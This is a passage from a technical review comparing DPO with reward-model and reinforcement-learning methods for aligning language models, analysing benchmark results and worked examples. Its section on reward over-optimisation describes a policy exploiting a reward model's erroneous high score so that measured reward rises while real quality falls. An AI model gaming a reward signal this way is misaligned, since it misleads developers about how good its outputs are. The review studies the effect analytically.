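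The weakest explicit model, RM-Mistral-7B, did no better than guessing and scored below both DPO-trained models in the benchmark. Even the best explicit model picked the wrong response about half the time, so a separate reward model does not guarantee good judgement. These figures concern style only, because Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness, and language models wrote all the responses.

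### Why wording affects the implicit reward more

Razin and colleagues trace the accuracy gap to what happens in a single training step. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer changes. After a step on one preference pair, the explicit reward of a new response y then changes in proportion to

h(y) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the hidden representation. The reward rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. Hidden representations tend to encode meaning, so the two responses can be similar in this sense without sharing any words.

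The change in the implicit reward also depends on which tokens match. Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer, and the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4, "Certainly" 0.3, "No" 0.2 and "Never" 0.1. If the pair marks "Yes" as chosen and "No" as rejected, the implicit reward of each word changes in proportion to

(1 for the chosen word, −1 for the rejected word, 0 for any other) − (π(chosen) − π(rejected))

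For the explicit reward, suppose the hidden representation is a single number for agreement, with 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Certainly", −0.9 for "Never" and −1 for "No". The changes are as follows, with a separate scale for each column:

| Response | Label | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Certainly | None | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Never | None | −1.8 | −0.2 |
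| No | Rejected | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The explicit reward now ranks "Certainly" above "Never". The implicit rewards of both words fall by the same amount, since both lose probability to "Yes", and further training on this pair never separates them. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training. An explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly, but only if the hidden representations encode the relevant difference. If they encoded word length instead of agreement in this example, the explicit reward would fail too.

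Longer responses share many tokens, so some learning carries over to new text. But raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the other words that could appear in its place, and these are often synonyms. Training can therefore reduce the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response.

Razin and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by training both kinds of reward, on a set of prompts, to prefer four statements of agreement over four of disagreement. Both rewards ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, so it nearly always preferred the disagreeing paraphrase. This is an extreme case because every prompt had the same eight responses, so the policy could fit the data by learning a few fixed phrases.

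The UltraFeedback results fit the theory less well. Rewording the test responses lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4, although the explicit reward remained more accurate. Razin and colleagues suggest that the original test responses were already, in effect, rewordings of the training data, with similar meanings but different words. If so, the implicit reward had lost much of its accuracy before the paraphrasing.

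### Is checking easier than writing?

A competing explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A reward model only has to check answers, whereas a DPO policy has to learn to write them.

Swamy and colleagues developed this idea to explain why training with a separate reward model can work better than DPO. The reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the pairs that trained it, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that if reward models and policies can represent the same rewards, and training is exact, then fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it gives the same result as DPO. Yet when they trained summarisation models both ways, using the DPO loss for each, the version with a reward model won more comparisons. That version was trained online, by sampling 25 summaries per prompt, ranking them with the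 reward model, and training on the best and the worst.

Swamy and colleagues hypothesise that a simple rule can describe what makes a good summary, while the policy that writes such summaries is more complicated. Neural networks tend to find simple functions first, so a reward model can learn the rule from relatively few pairs. Optimising against that reward model then restricts the search to policies that are best under some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. The benefit should disappear on tasks where checking is as hard as writing, and they tested two such tasks.

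One task was to write two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. Online training improved on DPO by about one percentage point at most. The other task replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. A reward model would need access to the reference summary to compute this score, and a policy with that access could copy the reference. Online training gave no improvement on this task.

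Razin and colleagues accept that this may help explain why policies trained with a reward model perform better, but they argue that it does not explain the difference in accuracy. An implicit reward can learn to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones without its policy learning to generate correct ones. If we multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β) and rescale, the implicit reward of any correct response becomes exactly δ higher than that of any incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. The total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference policy solved a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy would solve it only about once in 45,000.

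They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but computer scientists widely believe they are hard to find in general. Both rewards used a language model with 1 billion parameters. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, and the explicit reward did so in 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes.

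The proof shows that an accurate implicit reward exists, but not that training will find it from a limited number of pairs, so it does not refute Swamy and colleagues on its own. The experiment is stronger evidence, because training did find an accurate implicit reward on a task where checking is much easier than writing. The ROUGE-L result fits both explanations. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so an implicit reward that relies on them should have little disadvantage there. Telling the explanations apart would require a task where checking is as hard as writing but wording does not matter.

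### How many labels does each approach need?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches mathematically. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features of the prompt and response, and that the policy's log-probabilities, apart from the normaliser, are a weighted sum of d_P features. Finally, they assume that training finds the exact optimum of each loss.

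With n labelled pairs, they bound how far the learned policy's true average reward falls below the best possible one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

RLHF: √(d_R/n) + penalty term
DPO: d_P/(βn) + penalty term

The penalty term appears because both methods optimise reward minus a KL penalty, and it is at most β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. The omitted constants grow when the labelled pairs cover the features poorly. For β = 0.1, the other terms take these values:

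| Reward features | Policy features | Labelled pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.316 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

RLHF has the better bound when labels are scarce or the reward is much simpler than the policy. DPO's bound becomes better with enough labels. In the example, this takes 10,000 labeled pairs if the policy has 100 features, and a million if it has 1,000.

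DPO's advantage with many labels depends on keeping β fixed, but then the penalty term does not shrink as labels accumulate. RLHF can remove that term by setting β to zero. DPO cannot, because β is in the denominator of its other term. The best β for DPO is about √(d_P/n), which makes its whole bound proportional to √(d_P/n). Which method has the smaller bound then depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features.

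The result can favour DPO if the reward model is too simple. Suppose the closest weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to ε. The RLHF bound then increases by 2ε, however many labels there are. The increase for DPO is at most 2ε, and lowering β as labels accumulate can shrink it, provided the policy can still represent the optimum. DPO can reach this optimum without expressing the reward in the reward model's features.

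These bounds are hard to apply to language models. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have fewer labels than dimensions, which favours RLHF. But with 7 billion parameters as the dimension and 100,000 labels, √(d_R/n) is 265, while no policy can fall short by more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bounds therefore guarantee nothing at this scale unless the constants are tiny. A reward model also usually has about as many parameters as a policy built from the same network, so the argument for RLHF then depends on something like Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis that training finds a simple reward even in a large network.

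### Responses that the labels leave open

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-response example like the one in the first section. Its only preference label ranks y₁ above y₂, and the reference policy never produces y₃.

| Response | π_ref | A policy that minimises the DPO loss | The policy from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁, chosen | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
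| y₂, rejected | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃, not in the data | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Because π_ref is the same for y₁ and y₂, it cancels in the DPO loss, which becomes

log(1 + (π(y₂)/π(y₁))^β)

The loss is zero whenever π(y₂) is zero and π(y₁) is not. A policy can therefore give y₃ a probability of 0.9 and still have zero loss. PPO cannot learn such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that produces a response the reference policy never produces.

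Xu and colleagues prove that if a reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the best policy under that reward with a KL penalty also minimises the DPO loss, because the policy's implicit reward equals the model's reward up to a constant for each prompt. They use the example to show that some other policies minimise the DPO loss without being optimal for any such reward model.

The converse fails only because π_ref(y₃) is exactly zero. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, as a real language model does, every policy that also does so is optimal for its own implicit reward. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss then corresponds to a reward model that fits the pairs equally well, and the two sets of solutions are the same. The solution that training finds still differs, depending on how each kind of reward generalises to responses outside the data.

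The KL penalty protects against small reward errors on rare responses but not against large ones. Suppose π_ref(y₃) is 0.001, with the rest split evenly between y₁ and y₂. If the reward model scored y₃ 8.4α above y₁ and scored y₂ very low, PPO would still give y₃ a probability of 0.9. With α = 0.1, that gap is 0.84 points.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where only some of the pairs were labelled. Both DPO and the reward model overrated certain responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the flawed reward model but kept the probability of such responses low, because it applied the KL penalty to responses sampled from the policy.

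### Reward over-optimisation

Training against a reward model favors the responses it scores highest, including those it scores too highly. Early in training, most of the gain comes from responses that really are better. As the policy moves further from the reference policy, it can produce rare responses whose high scores are mistakes, and the reward model's score then keeps rising while quality falls.

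Adding a fifth response, E, to the running example shows both stages. Suppose the reward model correctly scores A, B, C and D at 2, 1, 0 and −1, but gives E a score of 5 when its true reward is −1. The reference policy produces E once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise produces A, B, C and D equally often. Lowering the temperature α moves the optimal policy further from the reference policy.

| Policy | Probability of E | Average score from reward model | True average reward |
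|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at α = 2 | 0.008 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Optimum at α = 1 | 0.049 | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Optimum at α = 1/2 | 0.583 | 3.68 | 0.19 |
| Optimum at α = 1/3 | 0.969 | 4.90 | −0.91 |

At α = 1/3, the policy is far worse than the one it started from, although its score has risen nearly tenfold. The reward model would have perfect accuracy on any test that did not include E.

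DPO can fail in the same way. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy that exploits a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs. If the labels cover only A to D, the DPO loss does not determine the probability of E. DPO also has no separate reward model, so there is no rising score to compare with the quality of the responses.

Li and colleagues' experiments with ReMax may include an example of over-optimisation. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with the public reward model UltraRM-13B on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They evaluated the trained model on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

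| ShareGPT prompts used in training | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92.78% |
| 20,000 | 94.78% |
| 40,000 | 92.80% |

The gain in win rate from the first 20,000 prompts was lost over the second 20,000. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Two percentage points on 805 instructions amount to 16 answers. If the two evaluations were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so chance could plausibly account for both the rise and the fall. Evidence of over-optimisation would also have to show that the reward-model score kept rising between 20,000 and 40,000 prompts, which the win rates cannot show.

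The longer run used twice as many prompts with no measured benefit. Developers can avoid this by saving copies of the policy during training, evaluating them with a judge other than the reward model, and keeping the best one. More accurate reward models should delay the point at which quality starts to fall, but benchmark accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether they will. Zhou and Li did not train any policies with the reward models they ranked, and they cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as evidence that a reward model's benchmark gains may not carry over to policies trained with it.

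## Do offline methods that use scores outperform DPO?

Offline methods that use scores have outperformed DPO in some published tests and done worse in others. When they do better, the gain seems to come mostly from training on more responses per prompt, and much less from the sizes of the scores. The largest improvement reported for NCA comes from an experiment on preference pairs, which have no scores.

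### InfoNCA and NCA on UltraFeedback

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on MT-bench and AlpacaEval, both with GPT-4 as the judge. On MT-bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. They also had people compare answers to the MT-bench questions to measure the model's win rate against DPO.

| Training method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against DPO |
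|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs per prompt | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | – |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single responses labelled as good or bad.

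InfoNCA has the highest score on both automatic benchmarks, and NCA has the highest win rate. But on AlpacaEval, NCA scores lower than DPO, IPO and KTO, none of which use scores in training. It trails DPO by 0.29 points, or about two of the 805 answers. InfoNCA leads DPO on the same benchmark by 14 answers. The standard error of the difference between two independent evaluations would be about 11 answers.

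The win rates are also noisy. Each corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 160, which suggests one judgement for each part of each question and would give a standard error of about four points. NCA's 59.4% is reasonably good evidence that it beats DPO with one pair per prompt, but it is only two wins more than DPO got with three pairs.

That result weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that adding pairs to DPO cannot match the new losses. Three-pair DPO has a higher win rate than InfoNCA and a higher AlpacaEval score than NCA, but a lower MT-bench score than either. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of their losses to convergence to the optimal policy, which they prove. At their default temperature of 0.01, however, InfoNCA uses almost nothing from the ratings except which response is best, which is exactly what DPO on three pairs uses. The two losses also push in the same direction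 at the start of training. InfoNCA pushes the best response up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25, while the three DPO losses together push the best up by 1.5 and each of the others down by 0.5.

DPO trained on all six pairs also uses the order of the three lower-rated responses, so it uses more information than InfoNCA does at this temperature. It still did no better than DPO trained on one pair. One possible reason is that lower-rated responses often have similar ratings, and DPO treats a small, unreliable difference like a large one.

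GPT-4 supplied the training ratings and also judged MT-bench and AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues chose these benchmarks to match the way the dataset defines reward. If GPT-4 is biased towards a certain style, a method that learns more from its ratings will pick up more of that bias and score higher for it. DPO's pairs came from the same ratings, so the problem affects every method in the table, and only the human comparison avoids it.

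The DPO baseline may also have used different training settings. The original table labels it Zephyr-β, the DPO model released in 2023, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the IPO and KTO baselines in their own setup, which used a memory-saving form of LoRA.

### Do more responses per prompt help?

An experiment by Chen and colleagues allows a better-matched comparison. They always kept the best response to each prompt and varied the number of other responses. The table shows MT-bench scores multiplied by ten.

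| Responses per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, MT-bench | NCA, AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 73.2 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

At a temperature of 0.01, InfoNCA with two responses is practically the same as DPO, and its scores are close to those of the DPO baseline. Most of InfoNCA's lead in the first table comes from using four responses instead of two, with the other settings unchanged. The best response stayed the same, so the gain did not come from better examples to imitate.

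The improvement is uneven. InfoNCA's AlpacaEval score fell slightly with three responses, and NCA's barely changed. The experiment also has no DPO run with twice the usual training, which would match the compute used with four responses.

More importantly, the experiment varies the number of responses but not the use of their scores. Chen and colleagues tried four higher temperatures, which make the sizes of the rating gaps matter more, but MT-bench scores depended less on the temperature than on β. They kept the lowest temperature as the default, so their tuning provides no evidence that the sizes of the gaps helped much.

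### An independent test of InfoNCA

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, compared InfoNCA with DPO on UltraFeedback using two base models. They also tested their own loss, multi-preference optimisation (MPO), which divides the responses to a prompt into those above and those below the mean score. In the running example the mean is 0.5, so A and B form the upper group, and the loss is

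−log[(exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B) + exp(u_C) + exp(u_D))]

where u is the implicit reward. The first step pushes A and B up by 0.25 each and C and D down by the same amount. A weighted version adds a multiple of each score's distance from the mean to the corresponding implicit reward. If that multiple is 1, the first pushes become +0.366, +0.134, −0.134 and −0.366, so the score sizes now matter.

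The next table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the benchmark, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, meaning they correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
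| DPO, all pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| MPO, one response against the rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Weighted MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

InfoNCA trails DPO in every column, although it uses more responses. On MT-bench, which both papers used, InfoNCA beat DPO with Mistral-7B (7.0 against 6.7), as Chen and colleagues had found, but not with Llama-3-8B (7.6 against 7.7). DPO on all pairs again did not improve on ordinary DPO. More responses per prompt can therefore help or hurt, depending on the loss.

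The results give mixed evidence on whether score sizes are useful. If the upper group contains only the best response, the MPO loss is identical to InfoNCA at a temperature of zero, which ignores the sizes. This appears to be the version labelled "one response against the rest", and it scores slightly higher than InfoNCA in all four columns. However, weighted MPO beats plain MPO by nearly two points on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, though not consistently on Arena-Hard. In further runs on instruction-tuned models, weighting raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.2 to 29.5 for Mistral and from 49.0 to 52.1 for Llama. These gains are the best evidence here that score sizes are useful, but they were reported by the method's developers, and weighting adds a setting to tune.

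Gupta and colleagues tested whether MPO outperforms DPO only because it trains on more text. With Mistral-7B, MPO on a quarter of the data scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO on half of it. If MPO used four responses per prompt and DPO used two, both runs trained on the same number of responses. MPO also outperformed DPO at every checkpoint when both methods had the same training time.

MPO's largest lead over DPO is harder to interpret. MPO scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with the instruction-tuned Llama model, compared with 40.3 for DPO. But the researchers copied the DPO figure from another paper, while for MPO they generated new responses and scored them with the Skywork reward model. Differences in the data, the scorer or the tuning could account for some of the gap.

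### Results for the other losses

Ji and colleagues report that EXO outperforms DPO and PPO on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following. When EXO trains on preference pairs, its label smoothing could explain part of any lead over ordinary DPO.

Wang compared GIFT with GRPO and two related online methods, but not with DPO. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, GIFT scored 48.8% against GRPO's 35.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 61.4% against 53.1% with a 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller GIFT model's answers averaged 4,291 tokens and the smaller GRPO model's 2,203, so the result at that size depends heavily on the length correction. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, the smaller GIFT model scored 3.0 and the smaller GRPO model 3.2. These results suggest that fitting rewards can compete with maximising them on fresh samples, but they aren't direct evidence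 on whether offline methods should use scores.

### NCA on reasoning pairs

Chen and colleagues' second experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. They trained on 220,000 of its pairs together with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. InfoNCA reduces to DPO on paired data, so the experiment compares DPO with the pairwise version of NCA. Neither uses scores, so any difference comes from the loss.

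| Benchmark | 7B, start | 7B, DPO | 7B, NCA | 8×7B, start | 8×7B, DPO | 8×7B, NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (general reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (school maths) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
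| TheoremQA (university-level maths) | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (short word problems) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Nearly all of NCA's ten-point lead over DPO with the 7B model comes from three sets of elementary word problems. NCA leads by 31 points on SVAMP, 28 on ASDiv and 20 on GSM-Plus. On the other five benchmarks, NCA averages 22.7 and DPO 22.4. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming, but on HumanEval the smaller NCA model did worse than both the DPO model and the starting model.

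On the larger model, by contrast, NCA improved the average by only 1.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 6.2, with the biggest losses on SVAMP, HumanEval and ASDiv. Most of NCA's lead therefore comes from avoiding a drop in performance. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that NCA keeps the likelihood of the chosen solutions from falling.

Chen and colleagues also prepared the two models differently. They fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's preferred solutions before comparing the losses, but used an existing general-purpose version of the smaller (7B) model. Because NCA pushes up the likelihood of chosen solutions, it may have taught the smaller model some of what fine-tuning had already taught the larger one. Developers could test this by fine-tuning the smaller model on the preferred solutions before applying each loss. If this explanation is right, NCA's lead over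 DPO should shrink.

Tuning is another uncertainty. Both losses used β = 0.1, a setting taken from an earlier recipe for these datasets. In the UltraFeedback experiments, Chen and colleagues had found that DPO could fail at some values of β while NCA was much less sensitive, so a single shared value can put DPO at a disadvantage. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, uses NCA throughout and cites more stable training as an advantage over DPO.

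### What happens when every loss is tuned?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most careful independent comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight losses on preference pairs, again without scores. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, and reported the best result.

Four of the losses, including DPO and IPO, depend on the gap between the two responses. The other four, including NCA, act on each response separately. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 19.0 on Arena-Hard and NCA scored 15.1, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. Every gap-based loss beat every per-response loss. A random division of the eight losses into two groups of four would produce this result 1 time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. The same separation appeared with Mistral-7B on both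 AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

The difference was much less clear in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, a GPT-4o judge preferred that model's output to the reference 91.2% of the time after DPO and 91.8% after NCA, a gap of three summaries out of 500.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, and gap-based losses did at least as well as separate ones. This is evidence against a general advantage for NCA in reasoning. The UltraInteract result came from different models and data, so the two findings don't directly conflict, but poor tuning of DPO is now a more plausible explanation for part of that result.

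Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the separation with the hypothesis that losses like NCA use some of the network's capacity on changes that do not improve the ranking. Suppose the implicit rewards are 3 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. DPO pushes the two apart with a strength of only 0.047, because the pair is already ranked correctly by a wide margin. NCA pushes the chosen reward down with a strength of 0.429, towards the value at which the push is zero, and the rejected reward down with a strength of 0.25. A model of intermediate capacity might then have less capacity left for pairs it still ranks wrongly, while on an easy task it could manage both. Small controlled experiments in the paper support this hypothesis.

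### NCA in text-to-speech

The October 2026 study by Vu and colleagues, cited earlier for its CosyVoice likelihood measurements, also covers a second speech model, GPT-SoVITS. For both models, the chosen responses were either human recordings or speech from a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS. These pairs also lack scores. The table gives the percentage of misrecognised words (lower is better) on two test sets, LibriTTS first and SEED second.

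| Speech model | Chosen responses | β | Before training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Human recordings | 0.1 | 3.87 / 4.27 | 4.59 / 6.33 | 3.76 / 3.74 |
| CosyVoice | Human recordings | 0.01 | 3.87 / 4.27 | 29.78 / 63.02 | 3.67 / 3.39 |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 0.1 | 3.87 / 4.27 | 3.27 / 2.60 | 3.62 / 3.24 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Human recordings | 0.1 | 9.50 / 4.27 | 18.12 / 5.25 | 9.71 / 3.97 |
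| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 0.1 | 9.50 / 4.27 | 7.54 / 4.46 | 7.20 / 4.52 |

When the chosen responses were human recordings, DPO made both models worse, and lowering β to 0.01 ruined CosyVoice. NCA stayed close to the starting model or improved on it. Converting the recordings into CosyVoice's speech tokens removed most of their advantage in intelligibility, so they were not very good training targets. Speech from Qwen3-TTS kept its advantage after conversion, and when it supplied the chosen responses, DPO gave CosyVoice lower error rates than NCA did. However, DPO also reduced the similarity to the intended speaker's voice from 0.731 to 0.712, while NCA left it unchanged.

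NCA was also less sensitive to changes in the training procedure. Vu and colleagues tried an extra first stage in which the chosen response began with expert speech and CosyVoice completed it. On LibriTTS, this lowered DPO's error from 4.59% to 4.26% with human recordings but raised it from 3.27% to 4.27% with Qwen3-TTS. NCA's error changed by at most 0.14 points in either case.

DPO and NCA can change a model by very different amounts at the same β. After training on Qwen3-TTS speech at β = 0.1, CosyVoice's average KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the expert speech, was 0.391 per token with DPO and 0.018 with NCA. DPO had changed the model about twenty times as much by this measure, which could explain both its larger gains from good targets and its larger losses from poor ones. NCA's results on human recordings improved when a lower β let the model move further from its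 starting point. Vu and colleagues did not test DPO at a β above 0.1, so their results don't show how much a higher β would reduce its instability.

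## Does reinforcement learning with a reward model outperform DPO?

Reinforcement learning with a reward model has usually outperformed DPO trained on a fixed dataset, but most of the advantage seems to come from training on fresh samples. DPO can also use fresh samples if a reward model or a checker labels them. In the most closely matched comparison, DPO with fresh samples did about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics and chat.

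### ReMax and DPO on dialogue

Li and colleagues compared ReMax with DPO by training Llama-2-7B (2023) on the full-hh-rlhf dialogues. They used 40% of the data to train the reward model and a separate 40% for reinforcement learning. DPO, PPO and ReMax started from the same supervised model. Each trained model then answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-4 chose between its answers and the supervised model's.

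ReMax won about 81% of comparisons against the supervised model, 31.4 points above the 50% expected from two identical models. This was a larger gain than any other method that started from the supervised model. Li and colleagues also ran ReMax on the model already trained with DPO, which raised the win rate to 84.7%. They conclude that DPO is a good starting point for reinforcement learning and that ReMax corrects DPO's errors on responses outside its training data.

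The evidence for combining the two is weaker than that for ReMax itself. The combination scored 3.3 points higher than ReMax alone, a difference of 27 of the 805 answers, with a standard error of about 1.9 points if the evaluations were independent. The combined run also had two rounds of training after supervised fine-tuning instead of one, so a longer ReMax run might have scored as well.

It is also unclear how fair the experiment was to DPO. Li and colleagues tried three values of β for DPO and kept the best, 0.05, but they don't make clear which pairs it trained on. If DPO used one of the 40% shares, it had about 45,000 preference labels, as many as the reward model, while ReMax had another 45,000 prompts. If DPO used both shares, it lost despite having twice as many labels as the reward model.

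The reward model ranked only 63% of held-out pairs correctly, but it could still produce a win rate of 81% because even a weak preference can have a large effect when training applies it to every answer. Suppose a reward model has learned only that detailed answers are better. It will often misrank two held-out responses that are about equally detailed. A policy can still raise its score by adding detail to all its answers, and a judge may prefer nearly all of them.

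These win rates do not correct for GPT-4's preference for long answers, so part of ReMax's lead could come from length. Li and colleagues print sample answers to a question about the best soil for a cactus. The supervised model's answer has about 50 words, DPO's about 60 and ReMax's about 220. The ReMax answer mentions drainage in five of its ten sentences. One sample is weak evidence about the average answer, however.

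### REINFORCE and RLOO against DPO

*Back to Basics* compared DPO with several methods that sample responses from the policy and score them with a reward model. These included RLOO, PPO, REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as its baseline, and a simplified policy gradient that keeps PPO's value model only as a baseline. They also included RAFT, which samples several responses to a prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the one with the highest reward.

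The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on the same dialogue data as Li and colleagues. On 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the models' output with the reference summaries or, for dialogue, with the preferred responses in the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Training method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average |
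|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 61.3 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| RAFT, two samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 55.8 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 54.6 |
| Policy gradient with value model | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 42.9 |

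RLOO has the best result in every column, but its lead over DPO depends on the model and the task. With two samples per prompt, RLOO leads on Pythia by 7.6 points for summaries and 8.6 for dialogue, but on Llama by only 0.3 for dialogue. With four samples, the Llama lead grows to 2.2 points, about the standard error for 1,000 prompts.

DPO outperformed both single-sample REINFORCE and PPO on the two dialogue tests, beating PPO by 10 and 30 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward model therefore did not always produce better results than DPO.

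Differences in answer length make the dialogue results harder to interpret. With Llama, DPO's answers averaged 104 tokens, RLOO's about 60 and PPO's only 17. If GPT-4 favoured longer answers, the comparison overstates DPO's performance and understates PPO's. RLOO might then lead DPO more clearly at equal length.

PPO's λ setting controls how much the advantages rely on the value model's predictions instead of the rewards that followed. At λ = 1, the value model serves only as a baseline. In these experiments, the reward after training fell steadily as λ went from 1 to 0. Clipping affected fewer than 5% of the loss terms on average, and turning it off made little difference. These results support leaving out both the value model and clipping, as ReMax does.

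*Back to Basics* did not test ReMax. It mentions using an extra sample to reduce noise, as ReMax does, but favors RLOO because RLOO also trains on every sample. The most similar method in the table is REINFORCE, which, like ReMax, trains on one response per prompt. ReMax could do better than REINFORCE did here because ReMax's baseline adapts to the prompt, unlike the running average that REINFORCE uses.

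### PPO and iterative DPO

Xu and colleagues judged PPO much more favourably. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model or a set of test programs labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. On the safety data, they repeated this for several rounds and reset the reference policy to the latest model each time.

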